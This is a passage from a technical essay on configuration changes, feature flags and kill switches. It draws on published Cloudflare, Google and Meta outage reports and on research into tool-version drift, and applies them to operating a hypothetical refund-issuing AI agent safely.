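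OpenAI's engineers changed this in the source code on February 27, 2026, making the command-line version of Codex fail closed, and planned to extend the change to other versions. By mid-March, the code tried up to five times within 15 seconds to fetch the requirements. If it still had none for a business or enterprise account, it would not load its configuration. The code determines what Codex does, so the page was probably out of date. But the page is newer than that version of the code, and OpenAI could have reversed the change in between. A company that depends on the requirements can check whether Codex fails closed by deleting the cached copy on a test machine, blocking the fetch, and starting Codex.

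The March code also limited how long Codex could rely on a cached copy of the rules. The copy expired after 30 minutes, and a background job replaced it every five minutes while Codex was running. According to OpenAI's page, new requirements apply "immediately", but with this code a session could start on rules that were almost 30 minutes old. The background job didn't change the rules of a running session, so a company that had just banned a tool would have to ask its developers to restart Codex.

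Both products have had to handle the period before their rules load. Vaughan (2026) describes an August fix for a gap in Codex's sign-in rules. During startup, Codex could use a stored credential before loading the rule that banned that credential. With the fix, Codex first checks a list on the local machine. If the combined rules leave no permitted way to sign in, Codex fails closed.

### Work that is already under way

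Turning off refunds doesn't recall a request that the payment system has already received, or money that has reached a customer. If the shop had a tool that refunded every customer affected by a late delivery, a single call that began before someone turned the tool off could still issue 500 refunds afterward. To stop partway, the tool would have to check the flag before each payment.

Held calls need a second check as well. Suppose the router holds a large refund for approval, an operator turns off all refunds, and a member of staff then approves the held one. The router in the first section would already have checked the flag, so it has to look again:

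```
function after_approval(call, session):
    if not flag("tool." + call.name, session):
        return refuse(call, "Refunds are off.")
    return run(call)
```

An agent may give part of its task to a sub-agent, which is another model running in its own loop. If the sub-agent's calls go through the same router, a change reaches both agents at the same time. If the sub-agent runs as a separate program, it has its own cache and delay. Some programs might copy the main agent's permissions into the sub-agent when it starts, and later changes would then never reach it. It is safer for the router to look up the flag for every call, whichever agent makes it.

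Scheduled jobs can miss a change. In Claude Code, an automated job that signs in with an API key from Anthropic's developer console belongs to a different organisation from the company's Claude accounts. Anthropic explains that settings for those accounts don't reach the job, so the company has to change how the job signs in or install the settings on the machine that runs it. A job also tends to start on a fresh machine without cached settings, so if the settings server is down, it may run unattended without any server-managed restrictions.

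### When a tool changes between the decision and the action

Engineers might replace a tool after the model has written a call but before the call runs. The call contains only the tool's name and its inputs, so the new version receives a call written for the old one. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) calls this problem schema-epoch drift.

Their clearest example involves software that lets agents use GitHub. Its tool for creating repositories makes them private by default in version 1.4.0 but public by default in version 1.3.0. A model given the 1.4.0 description can therefore omit the `private` field when it should create a private repository. If engineers roll back to 1.3.0 while the call is waiting for a person's approval, the approved call creates a public repository. Kim and Kang confirmed this with unmodified releases, using a local recorder to avoid creating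 real repositories.

They also tested a full agent with an invented tool. The model left out the recipient, and they changed the tool's default recipient while the call was waiting for permission. All 12 calls held this way used the new default. Comparing tool descriptions before and after an update won't always catch such a change. A call to version 0.22.2 of the database tool DBHub could change a database even in read-only mode. Version 0.22.6 refused the same call, although the tool's description hadn't changed.

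Kim and Kang's solution, formation-consistent dispatch, ties each call to the version of the tool that the model saw:

1. When the model writes a call, the program running the agent records the exact version behind the description.
2. It may also record one later or earlier version as a permitted replacement, if a checker finds that this particular call would stay within its approved effects there.
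3. When the call is ready, a gateway runs it on the original version if that is still available. It uses the replacement only after engineers have fully retired the original, and otherwise refuses the call.
4. A last check confirms the tool's version and configuration just before it acts.

After the model has written the call, the list of permitted versions can shrink but never grow. The checker in step 2 relies on a chain of two conditions, where ⊆ means "are all included in":

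```
actual effects ⊆ predicted effects ⊆ approved effects
```

Software checks that the predicted effects are within the approved ones. It can't fully check that the prediction covers everything the tool might do, so that depends on people having reviewed the tool's code correctly.

The researchers compared their method with three simpler policies. They prepared six approved calls under GitHub version 1.4.0, retired that version, and offered 1.3.0 in its place. Three calls specified a private repository, and three left the field out.

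| Policy | Explicitly private calls completed | Calls that would become public completed |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the original version | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Refuse the replacement for every call | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Allow the replacement for every call | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The numbers are small, but this software gives the same result each time, so more repetitions would add little. Across 32 releases of four tools, the researchers' code reviews handled 29 without changes and sent the other three to a person. The researchers chose releases from before and after known changes in behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how common such changes are or how well the method would work on an unfamiliar tool.

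The delay is minor for most agents. On a group of rented servers, the complete system typically added about 10 milliseconds when calls came one at a time. With 32 requests running at once, it handled 63% as many requests as an unprotected system. The gateway fails closed, meaning it stops running tools if it can't reach its registry of permitted versions.

A flag can change a tool's default without anyone installing a new version. Kim and Kang include flags in the record that identifies a tool, so changing a flag can count as changing the tool. A kill switch fits their rule because it only takes permission away. But if someone uses it after the gateway has accepted a call, the system needs to check again at the last step.

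The refund shop can get much of this protection more simply by requiring every refund call to state the order, amount and currency, so that a new default can't change them. In Kim and Kang's tests, a call that explicitly asked for a private repository got one on both versions. To guard against other changes, the shop can cancel any held refunds when it updates the tool and have the agent write them again. Some customers would wait a little longer, and staff would have to approve a few refunds twice.

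## Why do configuration changes cause global outages?

Large companies usually install a new version of a program one region at a time, so they can stop if the first region breaks. They often skip this precaution for configuration changes, which can reach every machine within seconds. If the programs can't handle the new value, they all fail together. Cloudflare and Google each had two outages of this kind in 2025 and published detailed accounts of them.

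### An oversized file at Cloudflare

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors. One of its services gives each request a bot score, which estimates whether a person or a program sent it, and customers use the score to decide which requests to let through. The model that computes the score needs a configuration file listing the traits, or "features", it uses as input. Cloudflare generates a new file every few minutes and sends it to its entire network.

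On November 18, 2025, one of these files took down much of Cloudflare's network. Prince (2025), the company's chief executive, traces the problem in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* to a change in permissions on the database that supplies the file. The program that builds the file queried the database for a table's columns without specifying which copy of the table to use. The change gave the program access to a second copy, so it listed features more than once.

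Cloudflare's servers set aside memory for at most 200 features, well above the 60 or so in normal use. The new file exceeded the limit, and the program that handles customers' traffic crashed. (Prince also says that the file doubled in size, which wouldn't take 60 features past 200, so one of these figures is probably loose.)

Engineers were introducing the permission change gradually across the database's machines, but every file those machines produced still went to the whole network. The network received either a good file or a bad one every five minutes, so it kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page also went down by coincidence, and engineers suspected an attack.

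Serious failures began between 11:20 and 11:28 UTC. By 13:37 the engineers were confident that the file had caused them, and by 14:30 they had put an earlier version on every server. The last services recovered at 17:06. For much of that time, most customers couldn't log in to Cloudflare's control panel because the login page relied on another Cloudflare service that had failed.

Some customers never saw an error. Instead, servers running an older version of the traffic program gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who blocked suspected bots would have turned away many real people, and a monitor that only counted errors would have missed the problem.

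### A kill switch that caused an outage

Seventeen days later, Cloudflare's engineers were responding to a newly discovered vulnerability in React, which many companies use to build websites. Cloudflare (2025) explains that they were gradually raising how much of each request its firewall could inspect, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Customers' traffic didn't depend on the tool, so the engineers turned it off with a kill switch, and the change reached every server within seconds.

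Cloudflare had used this kill switch successfully in earlier incidents, and staff followed the standard procedure. But they had never used it on a rule whose action was "execute", which means "run another set of rules". In simplified form, the code worked like this:

```
if rule is not switched off:
    rule.execute = run_other_rules(rule)

if rule.action == "execute":
    rule.execute.results = collect_results(rule)
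```

The first part correctly skipped the rule, but the second part still relied on `rule.execute`, which didn't exist, and produced an error. The bug had been in the code for years.

Errors began at 08:47 UTC on December 5 and reached their full extent within a minute. They affected customers who were on the older traffic program and used Cloudflare's standard firewall rules. These customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served. Automatic alerts went off at 08:50, engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and everything was working again a minute later.

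The refund shop could easily have a similar bug. Suppose that after each refund its program saves the payment's reference number:

```
result = route(call, session)
if call.name == "issue_refund":
    save_receipt(result.payment_id)
```

This works as long as refunds are on. When an operator turns them off, the router refuses the call, so there is no payment number to save and the program crashes. If one program runs all 200 sessions, the first refused refund could end every conversation. The shop could find this problem safely by turning refunds off for a single test session before it needed the switch.

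The software engineer Lorin Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage*, remains a strong supporter of kill switches. Operators can't predict every fault, so they benefit from many ways to change a running system. But each switch adds complexity, and with it new ways to fail. Hochstein also warns against concluding from two outages close together that Cloudflare had become less reliable. If a company had 12 outages a year at random times, the chance of exactly one in each month would be only about 0.005%.

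### A policy with blank fields at Google

Google's outage on June 12, 2025 began with Service Control, a program that runs checks on requests to Google's cloud services, such as whether the customer is within its quota. Ventrata, a Google customer, reprinted Google's full report in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

On May 29, Google began installing a version of Service Control with new quota checks, one region at a time. The rollout revealed no problems because the faulty code would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout. Two weeks later, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy with blank fields entered the database. Google copied it to every region within seconds, because quotas apply worldwide. Service Control read the blank fields, ran the faulty code and crashed, then crashed again each time it restarted.

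Google had prepared an off switch, which it calls a "red button", for the new checks. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, had the switch ready to roll out after about 25, and finished the rollout within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In one of the largest, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded their shared database, and full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. The copies should have waited for random and increasingly long periods before retrying, which would also have helped in LaunchDarkly's outage that October.

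Google's public status page ran on infrastructure that had also failed, so the company took about an hour to post its first notice. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too. Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Arent Enough*, thought the engineers responded quite fast but was surprised that Google had no separate channel for telling customers.

In its incident report, Google blames the outage partly on a missing feature flag and says that with one, engineers would have caught the fault in staging, the test stage before wide release. In *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, Hochstein (2025) asks how staging would have exposed the fault, given that the code had run in production for two weeks without showing it.

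A flag alone would not have been enough to prevent the outage, because the crash required both the new code and a policy with blank fields. If Google had turned on a flag region by region and reached the last region by June 11, the policy would still have crashed Service Control everywhere. The flag would have limited the damage only if somebody had tried such a policy while the new checks were on in only a few regions. A flag makes a test like this safer, but engineers still have to think of the test. Google nevertheless decided to put all changes to critical programs behind flags that are off by default.

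### A flag turned off by mistake

A few weeks earlier, on May 19, a flag caused an outage at Google. Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025) describes a configuration change to Compute Engine, the service that rents out virtual machines. The change accidentally turned off a flag that controlled how one part of the service reported each machine's state to other parts. Safety checks should have made the rollout gradual, but they failed to trigger, and the change spread rapidly.

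The flag mattered most for "spot" machines, which Google rents out cheaply on the condition that it can take them back. These machines began to get stuck while shutting down, and the backlog slowed requests to create or change machines of every type in two American regions. At worst, a typical request took minutes instead of seconds, and the slowest took hours. Machines already running continued to work normally.

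The outage lasted 8 hours and 42 minutes, though reversing the change took only 26 minutes. Google's monitoring alerted engineers 45 minutes after the trouble started, and they began the reversal 6 hours and 21 minutes after that. Google doesn't explain the delay. Engineers probably have fewer clues when a backlog grows slowly than when a crash starts right after a change.

The best-known outage of this type began on July 19, 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its software. About 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file in less than an hour and a half, but many computers kept crashing at startup before they could download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

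### What the outages have in common

The programs that failed relied too heavily on their own company's data being valid. Cloudflare's servers were built to handle bad files from outside the company, but this one came from Cloudflare itself. Service Control likewise could not handle blank fields in a Google policy. This is an old problem. *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (Colyer, 2019) summarises a study of Microsoft Azure in which changes to data formats accounted for 21% of the software bugs behind severe incidents.

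Gradual releases didn't protect either company because they test code only under the conditions that occur during the release. Google's faulty code never ran during its rollout, and Hochstein compares it to a land mine that nobody stepped on. Cloudflare's engineers had never applied the kill switch to an "execute" rule. For the refund shop, a week at 5% of customers tests ordinary refunds well, but might not include any foreign-currency refunds or any use of the kill switch.

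Some recovery tools depended on what had failed. Cloudflare's customers couldn't log in, and Google couldn't update its status page. In Cloudflare's December outage, however, the system that had delivered the bad change still worked, so it could deliver the correction just as quickly.

| Outage | From first failures to start of repair | From start of repair to its completion everywhere |
|---|---|---|
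| Google, May 19 | 7 hours 6 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Google, June 12 | About 10 minutes | About 30 minutes |
| Cloudflare, November 18 | About 2 hours 10 minutes | 53 minutes |
| Cloudflare, December 5 | 24 minutes | 1 minute |

In three of the four outages, engineers spent longer getting to the right repair than carrying it out. A faster flag platform would have saved little time in those cases, but a record of every recent change and when it took effect might have saved more. The record would have to include changes that seem unrelated, since few people investigating website errors would start with database permissions.

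### How often is configuration to blame?

Published outage reports suggest that configuration is a leading cause of outages. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* covers thousands of the company's internal reports from 2010 to 2017. New versions of programs triggered 37% of the outages, configuration changes triggered 31%, and hardware triggered 2%.

Configuration seems to play a larger part in the widest outages. In *Cloud Uptime Archive*, Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues (2025) classified a year of public reports from Google's and Microsoft's clouds, all from 2020. Configuration errors were the most common cause overall, and they led by a wide margin in outages that affected several regions. In outages confined to one region, overload and failing machines were also leading causes. This makes sense because a bad setting can spread across regions, while a broken machine affects its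 own building. The software engineer Dan Luu, drawing on public reports in *Reading postmortems*, also names configuration bugs as the most common cause of "really bad outages".

These counts have large gaps. About 46% of the outages that Talluri and colleagues examined had no stated cause, and they excluded Amazon's cloud because Amazon gave a cause for only 2.1% of events. Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty when they collected incident reports for *CloudIR-Bench*, a test of language models. Many reports contained little more than a statement that the company had resolved the problem. If companies explain some kinds of failure more readily than others, the percentages will be biased.

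Recent news reports are also incomplete. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine outages that made headlines between November 12 and 17, 2026, at organisations including Apple, United Airlines and the US National Security Agency. Hochstein could find no details about the causes of three of them. None of the other six was clearly due to a configuration change, although Apple blamed an unspecified "internal update". Nine outages are too few to overturn the earlier counts, but many large failures do start in other ways.

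Code failures and configuration failures also overlap. One reader of Hochstein (2021), *Why do config changes keep coming up in major incidents?*, pointed out that faulty new code behind a flag does no harm until somebody turns the flag on. Investigators may then record a configuration change as the cause. As companies put more code behind flags, configuration's share of outages could rise even if the number of bugs stayed the same.

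The most important gap in outage reports is that they leave out the changes that went well. If Google made ten times as many configuration changes as software releases, its figures would mean that each release was about 12 times as likely to cause an outage as each configuration change (37 ÷ 31 × 10). If it made equal numbers of both, the risks would be similar. Google's published table doesn't include the number of releases or configuration changes, so readers can't use it to work out how dangerous a typical configuration change is.

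Hochstein suggested that configuration changes cause outages partly because companies put more effort into tools for releasing code safely than into equivalent tools for configuration. At Netflix, for instance, the release system could introduce code region by region well before it could do so for configuration. Hochstein also pointed out that engineers rarely test a configuration value before using it. Hochstein rejected the idea that configuration only seems dangerous because companies change it so often, but had no data to settle the question.

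For the refund shop, the risk per change matters less than how much damage the worst change could do. The shop might change its flags a thousand times without trouble and then lose more money in an hour than all those changes had saved.

### When a fast global change is worth the risk

Companies distribute some security configuration quickly because a slow rollout gives attackers more time. Cloudflare refreshes its bot file every few minutes because bot operators keep changing tactics, and a file that took a day to reach every server would often be out of date when it arrived. CrowdStrike sent its files out quickly for a similar reason. A gradual rollout would have reduced the damage from each company's bad file, but it would also have left some customers exposed for longer every time the file was good.

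Staging can also cause problems. While a change is rolling out, different regions follow different rules. Google now plans to spread quota changes gradually, and Hochstein wonders whether the company will someday report an outage caused by inconsistent quotas across regions. A system for staged rollouts also takes time to build. After the December outage, The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare’s latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* estimated that staging all of Cloudflare's global configuration could take months.

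But urgency doesn't explain every fast change. On December 5, Cloudflare's engineers were gradually rolling out an urgent change to protect customers from the React vulnerability. The network broke because of a different change, which turned off an internal tool that nobody needed at the time. That change went everywhere at once because the kill switch always worked that way. A platform that offered both gradual and immediate rollout would have let the engineers choose the gradual one.

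A sensible rule for agents is to grant tools slowly and withdraw them quickly. If the refund tool is paying the wrong people, the shop loses money until it turns the tool off. If a new tool is working well, keeping it at 5% for a few more days does little harm. But withdrawing a tool also carries risk, since two of the outages began when somebody turned something off. The shop should therefore occasionally turn each tool off for a few sessions and check that those conversations continue properly, so that it can turn the tool off everywhere in an emergency with much less risk.

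### If a flag gives every agent a tool at once

An agent with a tool it shouldn't have may produce no errors. The vendor from earlier supplies a support agent to 100 client shops that together make 178,800 tool calls a minute. Suppose an employee means to turn on automatic refunds for one shop, but leaves out the targeting rule and turns them on for all 100. If one call in 100 is a refund, the agents start paying out 1,788 refunds a minute, including at shops that wanted a person to approve each one. Every payment succeeds, and customers who receive refunds are unlikely to complain.

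Cloudflare's alerts on December 5 went off after three minutes because servers were returning error codes. In three minutes, the vendor's agents would issue 5,364 refunds. These refunds would produce no error codes, so the vendor might take much longer to notice. If it took 45 minutes, as Google did in May, the agents would issue 80,460. Correcting the flag would not reverse the refunds the way correcting a configuration restores a website that has been down.

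Companies already find it harder to detect faults automatically in AI services than in other cloud services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in the generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. It was often users who noticed a model's poor or inappropriate answers. The AI services' immaturity may explain part of the gap, since nearly half were still in development or preview. The services also mostly produced text, and a customer is more likely to report a bad answer than an undeserved refund.

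The vendor therefore needs to monitor what its agents do as well as whether they fail. Counting refunds would reveal a jump from 12 a minute to 1,788. A mistaken increase in the refund limit might raise the average payment without changing the number of refunds, so the vendor should also track the total amount paid. It should compare each shop with its own history, because in combined figures the largest client's refunds could hide a problem at a small one.

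A blank value, like the one that crashed Service Control, could also cause harm without a crash. If `refund.limit` were missing when the shop's router checked a refund against it, a router written in Python would stop with an error, because Python can't compare a number with a missing value. In JavaScript, checking whether a refund of 5,000 exceeded the undefined limit would return false, so the router would pay the refund.

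A safer router checks the value before using it:

```
limit = flag("refund.limit", session)
if limit is not a number or limit < 0 or limit > 100:
    limit = 0
    alert staff
```

After its June outage, Google decided to make Service Control fail open, so that a broken quota check would no longer block customers' requests. That is reasonable for quotas, where a mistake usually means that somebody uses too much computing for a while. With refunds, failing open would mean paying any amount the agent requested. Falling back to a limit of zero would leave the decision to staff, who would probably also be the first to notice that something was wrong.

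## Can configuration be managed as strictly as code?

A company can put a configuration change through almost the same controls as a code change. Software checks the new value, a colleague reviews it, tests run the program with it, and a few machines receive it before the rest. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of incident reports, found that configuration changes often get less care than this, although they are as risky as code changes.

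Facebook built one of the best-documented systems of this kind. By 2015 its staff and software were changing configuration thousands of times a day, and any engineer could change live settings. *Fail at Scale* (2015), by the Facebook engineer Ben Maurer, reports that the company had only two weeks without an incident in one six-month period. Those were the week of Christmas and a week when employees were busy with peer reviews. Most of the incidents were minor, but the pattern suggests that many came from people making changes.

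### Checks, history and review

Facebook's engineers write short programs, mostly in Python, that generate the configuration files its servers read. A schema sets the type of each value, so nobody can enter text where a program expects a number. Engineers can also add validators, which are rules about what values make sense. In the refund shop, a validator could apply the router's test of `refund.limit` before anyone saves the value, though it would still accept 90 from somebody who meant 9.

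A schema would also have missed the vendor's mistake in the last section, when an employee gave automatic refunds to all 100 client shops instead of one. "On for everyone" is a perfectly valid value. To catch the mistake, a validator has to compare the new rules with the old ones:

```
before = count_shops(old_rules, "tool.issue_refund")
after  = count_shops(new_rules, "tool.issue_refund")
if after > before + 5:
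    reject("This gives refunds to too many shops at once.")
```

Facebook keeps its configuration in Git, the version-control software that programmers use for code. Git records every version, so engineers can easily return to an earlier one. The history also helps them find the cause of a failure. According to Maurer, when a request fails, Facebook's tools list any recently changed settings that the request used. Without that filter, engineers would have too many recent changes to read through.

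A second person then reviews the change, as with code. Reviewers would have been more likely to catch the vendor's mistake if the platform had shown them "1 shop → 100 shops" instead of a missing line in a rule. But *Configuration Testing* (Xu and Legunsen, 2019) says that the errors behind real failures tend to break subtle requirements that reviewers and validators both miss, and are rarely simple typos. Nobody could have reviewed the file behind Cloudflare's November outage, because a program generated a new one every few minutes.

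### Testing the program with the new value

Checking a value doesn't help if the value is valid and the code is faulty. Xu and Legunsen cite Facebook's finding that 22% of its configuration-related incidents came from valid changes that triggered bugs in code. Ordinary tests often miss these bugs because the tests use hard-coded values, and programs have too many possible settings to test them all.

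Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures*, test only the values that are about to go live. Their method converts a program's existing tests into "ctests", which read their settings from the proposed configuration. When somebody changes a setting, the system runs the ctests that depend on it. A ctest for the refund shop might be:

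```
function test_refund_request(flags):
    session = start_test_session(flags)
    request_refund(session, amount = 20)
    assert session.is_running
```

This test passes with refunds on. If an operator is about to turn them off, the ctest runs with that setting and exposes the bug from the last section, in which the program crashes because it has no payment number to save.

Some tests are harder to convert. If this one checked that the customer had received the money, it would fail whenever refunds were off, even if the program worked correctly. The researchers' software therefore looks for tests that assume a particular value for a setting and doesn't use them to check that setting.

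They tried the method on 64 real failures from five open-source data systems. In 51 cases the new value was wrong, and in the other 13 a valid value exposed a bug. They compared ctests with Spellcheck, which checks the types of values, and PCheck, which checks configuration inside a system that is already deployed. The figures for those two are the most they could have caught:

| Method | Wrong values caught | Bugs exposed by valid values caught | Total |
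|---|---|---|---|
| Spellcheck | 3 of 51 | 0 of 13 | 3 of 64 |
| PCheck | 41 of 51 | 0 of 13 | 41 of 64 |
| Ctests, generated automatically | 41 of 51 | 10 of 13 | 51 of 64 |
| Ctests, some rewritten by hand | 51 of 51 | 11 of 13 | 62 of 64 |

In one of the failures, someone turned on permission checks in the data-processing system Hadoop. The change was valid, but a bug then made Hadoop reject one of its own maintenance commands. The fault stayed hidden until someone used the command.

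The total of 62, or 97%, is probably optimistic because the researchers rewrote tests for failures they already knew about. The 51 failures caught without rewriting tests, or 80%, are a better guide to what a company would catch with little extra work. Ctests missed two failures because no existing test ran the faulty code.

The researchers also generated 1,055 wrong values and ran the ctests on them without rewriting any tests. The ctests missed 300. In about three-quarters of the misses, the tests either never triggered the problem or didn't check for it, and many of the problems affected only things like speed. The ctests raised no false alarms on 92 published configuration files. Checking a file took about 2 to 48 minutes on average, depending on the system, which is fine for a planned change but too slow for an emergency.

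*Configuration testing for Borg at Google* (SPLASH, 2023) reports that hundreds of engineers use Google's in-house tool for testing the configuration of Borg, the system that runs programs in its data centres. Tests like these suit an agent's router and the code around it, which should give the same result every time, but they can't establish whether the model will use a new tool sensibly.

### Releasing to a few servers first

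The change then goes through a canary test, in which a few machines receive it while software monitors them for problems. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* gives an example that starts with 20 servers and continues with a cluster of several thousand. If the metrics get worse, the system automatically reverses the change. The test took about ten minutes, and an approved change then reached hundreds of thousands of servers in about 15 seconds.

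Facebook ran canary tests even on changes that affected only 1% of users. Maurer explains that such a change can still crash servers that also serve other people. Likewise, a 5% rollout at the refund shop limits how many customers can get refunds from the agent, but a crash could still end every conversation in the same program.

Even so, 16% of Facebook's most serious incidents over three months involved configuration. *Facebook Configuration Management (Six)*, from Continuous Delivery 2.0, summarises the company's three categories of error: obvious mistakes such as typos, problems that appear only under heavy load, and bugs in code. In one case the canary test detected a problem, but an engineer ignored the result and released the change. Servers then crashed because of a bug that depended on the exact timing of events.

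People still retry bad configuration changes after they fail. In Meta's *Configurations* (2026), a podcast interview with two of the company's engineers, one describes somebody who tried a bad change several times, apparently taking each failure for a false alarm. Meta's software, which now compares repeated attempts, detected that these had failed in the same way and issued a warning to stop. The engineer says this prevented a major outage. Another change, to Instagram, reached four regions before engineers identified and reversed it, so users saw errors.

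A canary test can also pass because the program hasn't read the new value yet. Some of Meta's services read certain settings only when they start, and its engineers consider these settings among the riskiest and hardest to test, so Meta restarts some services during the test. The refund shop needs a similar precaution because its router decides at the start of each conversation whether the agent can issue refunds. If the shop monitored only conversations that were already open when it turned on refunds, it would miss any harm from the change, because the agent couldn't issue refunds in those conversations.

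### Cloudflare's "Fail Small" programme

Two weeks after its December 2025 outage, Cloudflare announced a company-wide programme to prevent a repeat. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledges that the company had long released code in stages but had not done the same with configuration. New code went to employees first, then to a growing share of customers, and software could reverse it automatically. The company's Quicksilver system sent configuration changes to 90% of servers within seconds. Cloudflare planned to finish most of the programme by the end of March 2026, and the work continued into April.

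The main addition is Snapstone, a system that bundles configuration into a package and releases it in steps. It monitors the network's health at each step and reverses the change if something goes wrong. Cloudflare's teams could already do this, but each had to do a lot of work to set it up, so many didn't. Snapstone can protect any piece of configuration a team chooses, including a data file like the one that caused the November outage or a switch like the one that caused the December outage. Cloudflare says most of its internal configuration changes no longer reach the whole network instantly.

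Engineers also reviewed what each important product does when it receives bad configuration. Each one now keeps using its last good version if it has one, and otherwise fails open or closed, depending on which is better for that product. Cloudflare chose to have bot detection fail open because letting some bots through does less harm than taking customers' websites offline.

Cloudflare is also splitting some services into separate copies for different groups of customers. Workers, which runs customers' own programs, has a copy that serves only free customers and receives changes first. In one week Cloudflare began more than 50 releases this way. A vendor of support agents might release changes first to the shops with the smallest refunds, which aren't necessarily those that pay the vendor least.

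The programme also dealt with emergency access. In both outages, Cloudflare's own security systems had kept staff from reaching the tools they needed. Only a handful of people could use the backup routes, which reached only some of the tools. Cloudflare has since built backup authorisation methods for 18 key services, and more than 200 staff took part in a drill on April 7, 2026. However, wider emergency access also gives an attacker more accounts to target.

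Cloudflare wrote an internal rulebook, the Codex (unrelated to OpenAI's coding agent), to avoid repeating old mistakes. One rule requires programs to check that the systems they depend on are in the expected state. AI reviewers check all new code against the rules, and any code that seems to break one needs an additional human review.

Cloudflare says this work would have prevented both outages. That is plausible, since each bad change soon produced a flood of errors that a staged release should detect. But Cloudflare is judging its own system against outages whose causes it already knew. Its report doesn't include the number of bad changes Snapstone has stopped or the time staff took to regain access during the drill. Meta's engineers are also judging their own work, though they describe specific changes their system caught.

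### Delays, false alarms and faults that look healthy

Staged release delays good changes as well as bad ones. If the shop ran a ten-minute canary test before turning off refunds, the agent would issue 120 refunds during the test. Some of Meta's slower rollouts take about two hours, during which the agent would issue 1,440. Customers can also be paying partly for speed. One company in *Failures and Fixes* reported that its customers loved being able to change their security settings worldwide within seconds.

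Adding more health checks doesn't always make releases safer, because each one sometimes rejects a safe change. If false alarms are independent, the chance that a safe change passes every check is:

```
P(pass) = p1 × p2 × ... × pn
```

Here `p1` is the chance that a safe change passes the first check, and so on. With 20 checks that each pass a safe change 99% of the time, the result is 0.99²⁰, or 82%, so nearly one safe change in five is blocked. @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, by an engineer at Meta, gives a hypothetical example in which going from three checks to six lowers the pass rate from 86% to 23%. Removing the worst check raises it to 76%.

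Meta measures false alarms by running each check on a change to a setting that no program reads. Such a change can't break anything, so any failure must be a false alarm. Meta then skips the least reliable checks until they improve. This cut the average failure rate of individual canary tests by more than two-thirds, though a skipped check might have caught one large incident. Skipping them still seems worthwhile, because engineers who see constant false alarms will start ignoring the real ones.

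Health checks are best at finding crashes. A reviewer of *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* asked how a short canary test would notice a program that slowly uses up its memory, or a change that harms a different service. The Cloudflare servers that gave every visitor a bot score of zero would have passed a check that counted only errors.

An agent that misuses a tool is even harder to catch this way. A 5% rollout of the refund tool would produce about six refunds in ten minutes. That is enough to reveal a tool that always crashes, but the shop still needs the days of audited refunds described earlier to catch one that occasionally pays the wrong amount.

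AI is also increasing the number of changes that companies have to check. The expected number of incidents is the number of changes multiplied by the risk of each. If AI triples the number of changes, each has to be a third as risky to keep incidents level. Meta's engineers see this as their biggest challenge. One idea they are exploring is to put all new code behind configuration so they can turn off a faulty change in seconds. Their configuration system would then have to handle even more changes.

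### Fast and slow paths for an agent's settings

Cloudflare now considers instant worldwide changes useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". The rule of granting tools slowly and withdrawing them quickly extends to an agent's other settings:

| Change | Release |
|---|---|
| Turn refunds on, or extend them to more customers | Slow |
| Raise the refund limit | Slow |
| Turn off the fraud check | Slow |
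| Turn refunds off | Fast |
| Lower the refund limit | Fast |
| Turn on the fraud check | Fast |
| Change the model or system prompt | Slow |

A change can take the fast path if it doesn't let the agent do anything new. This is harder to judge when a flag has many targeting rules, since reordering them may allow refunds for some customers and block them for others. The shop can avoid the problem by giving staff an emergency button that can only turn refunds off for everyone. The button is also easy to use under pressure. Google's *Configuration Design and Best Practices* describes that ease of use as essential during an incident. An attacker who got hold of the button could annoy customers by blocking refunds but couldn't use it to issue any.

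Automatic reversal needs the same distinction. Software should be free to reverse a change that gave the agent more power, but only a person should reverse one that took power away. Suppose staff turn off refunds because the agent is paying thieves. Refused calls jump, more customers ask for a person, and a health check fails. If the system responds by turning refunds back on, the thieves can start again.

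However, removing something can also break a system, as Cloudflare's kill switch did. A short canary test may not catch such a failure, and it delays the full shutoff. If the shop turned refunds off for 20 of its 200 sessions and waited a minute before turning them off for the rest, the other 180 sessions would issue about 11 refunds in that minute. The 20 test sessions would attempt only 1.2 refunds on average, and there is a 30% chance that they would attempt none, in which case the test would reveal nothing.

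A better option would be a test session in which software deliberately requests a refund. The emergency button could turn refunds off there first, check that the conversation continues, and then turn them off everywhere. If this took five seconds, about one refund would go through in the meantime. The shop could also run this test every night and whenever it installs new code.

If the test session does crash, staff have to choose between ending 200 conversations and continuing to pay thieves. For the refund shop, ending the conversations is probably better, because customers can start new ones and the shop may never get its money back.

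## What harm do old flags do?

Checks on configuration changes do little about a flag that nobody has changed for years. Suppose the refund shop once put a new refund form behind a flag called `new-refund-form`. Every customer has had the new form for two years, but the flag and the code for the old form are still there, so anyone who can edit the flag can bring the old form back. A programmer who needs a flag in a hurry might also reuse the name for something else. Flag debt is the burden and risk of keeping flags, and the code behind them, after they are no longer needed.

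Day to day, old flags mostly waste engineers' time. *Introducing Piranha* (Barik, Ramanathan and Sridharan, 2020) reports that engineers at the ride-hailing company Uber had to work out what obsolete flags did and keep testing branches that no longer ran. An error in the flag system could also make an old branch run again.

### Knight Capital's reused flag

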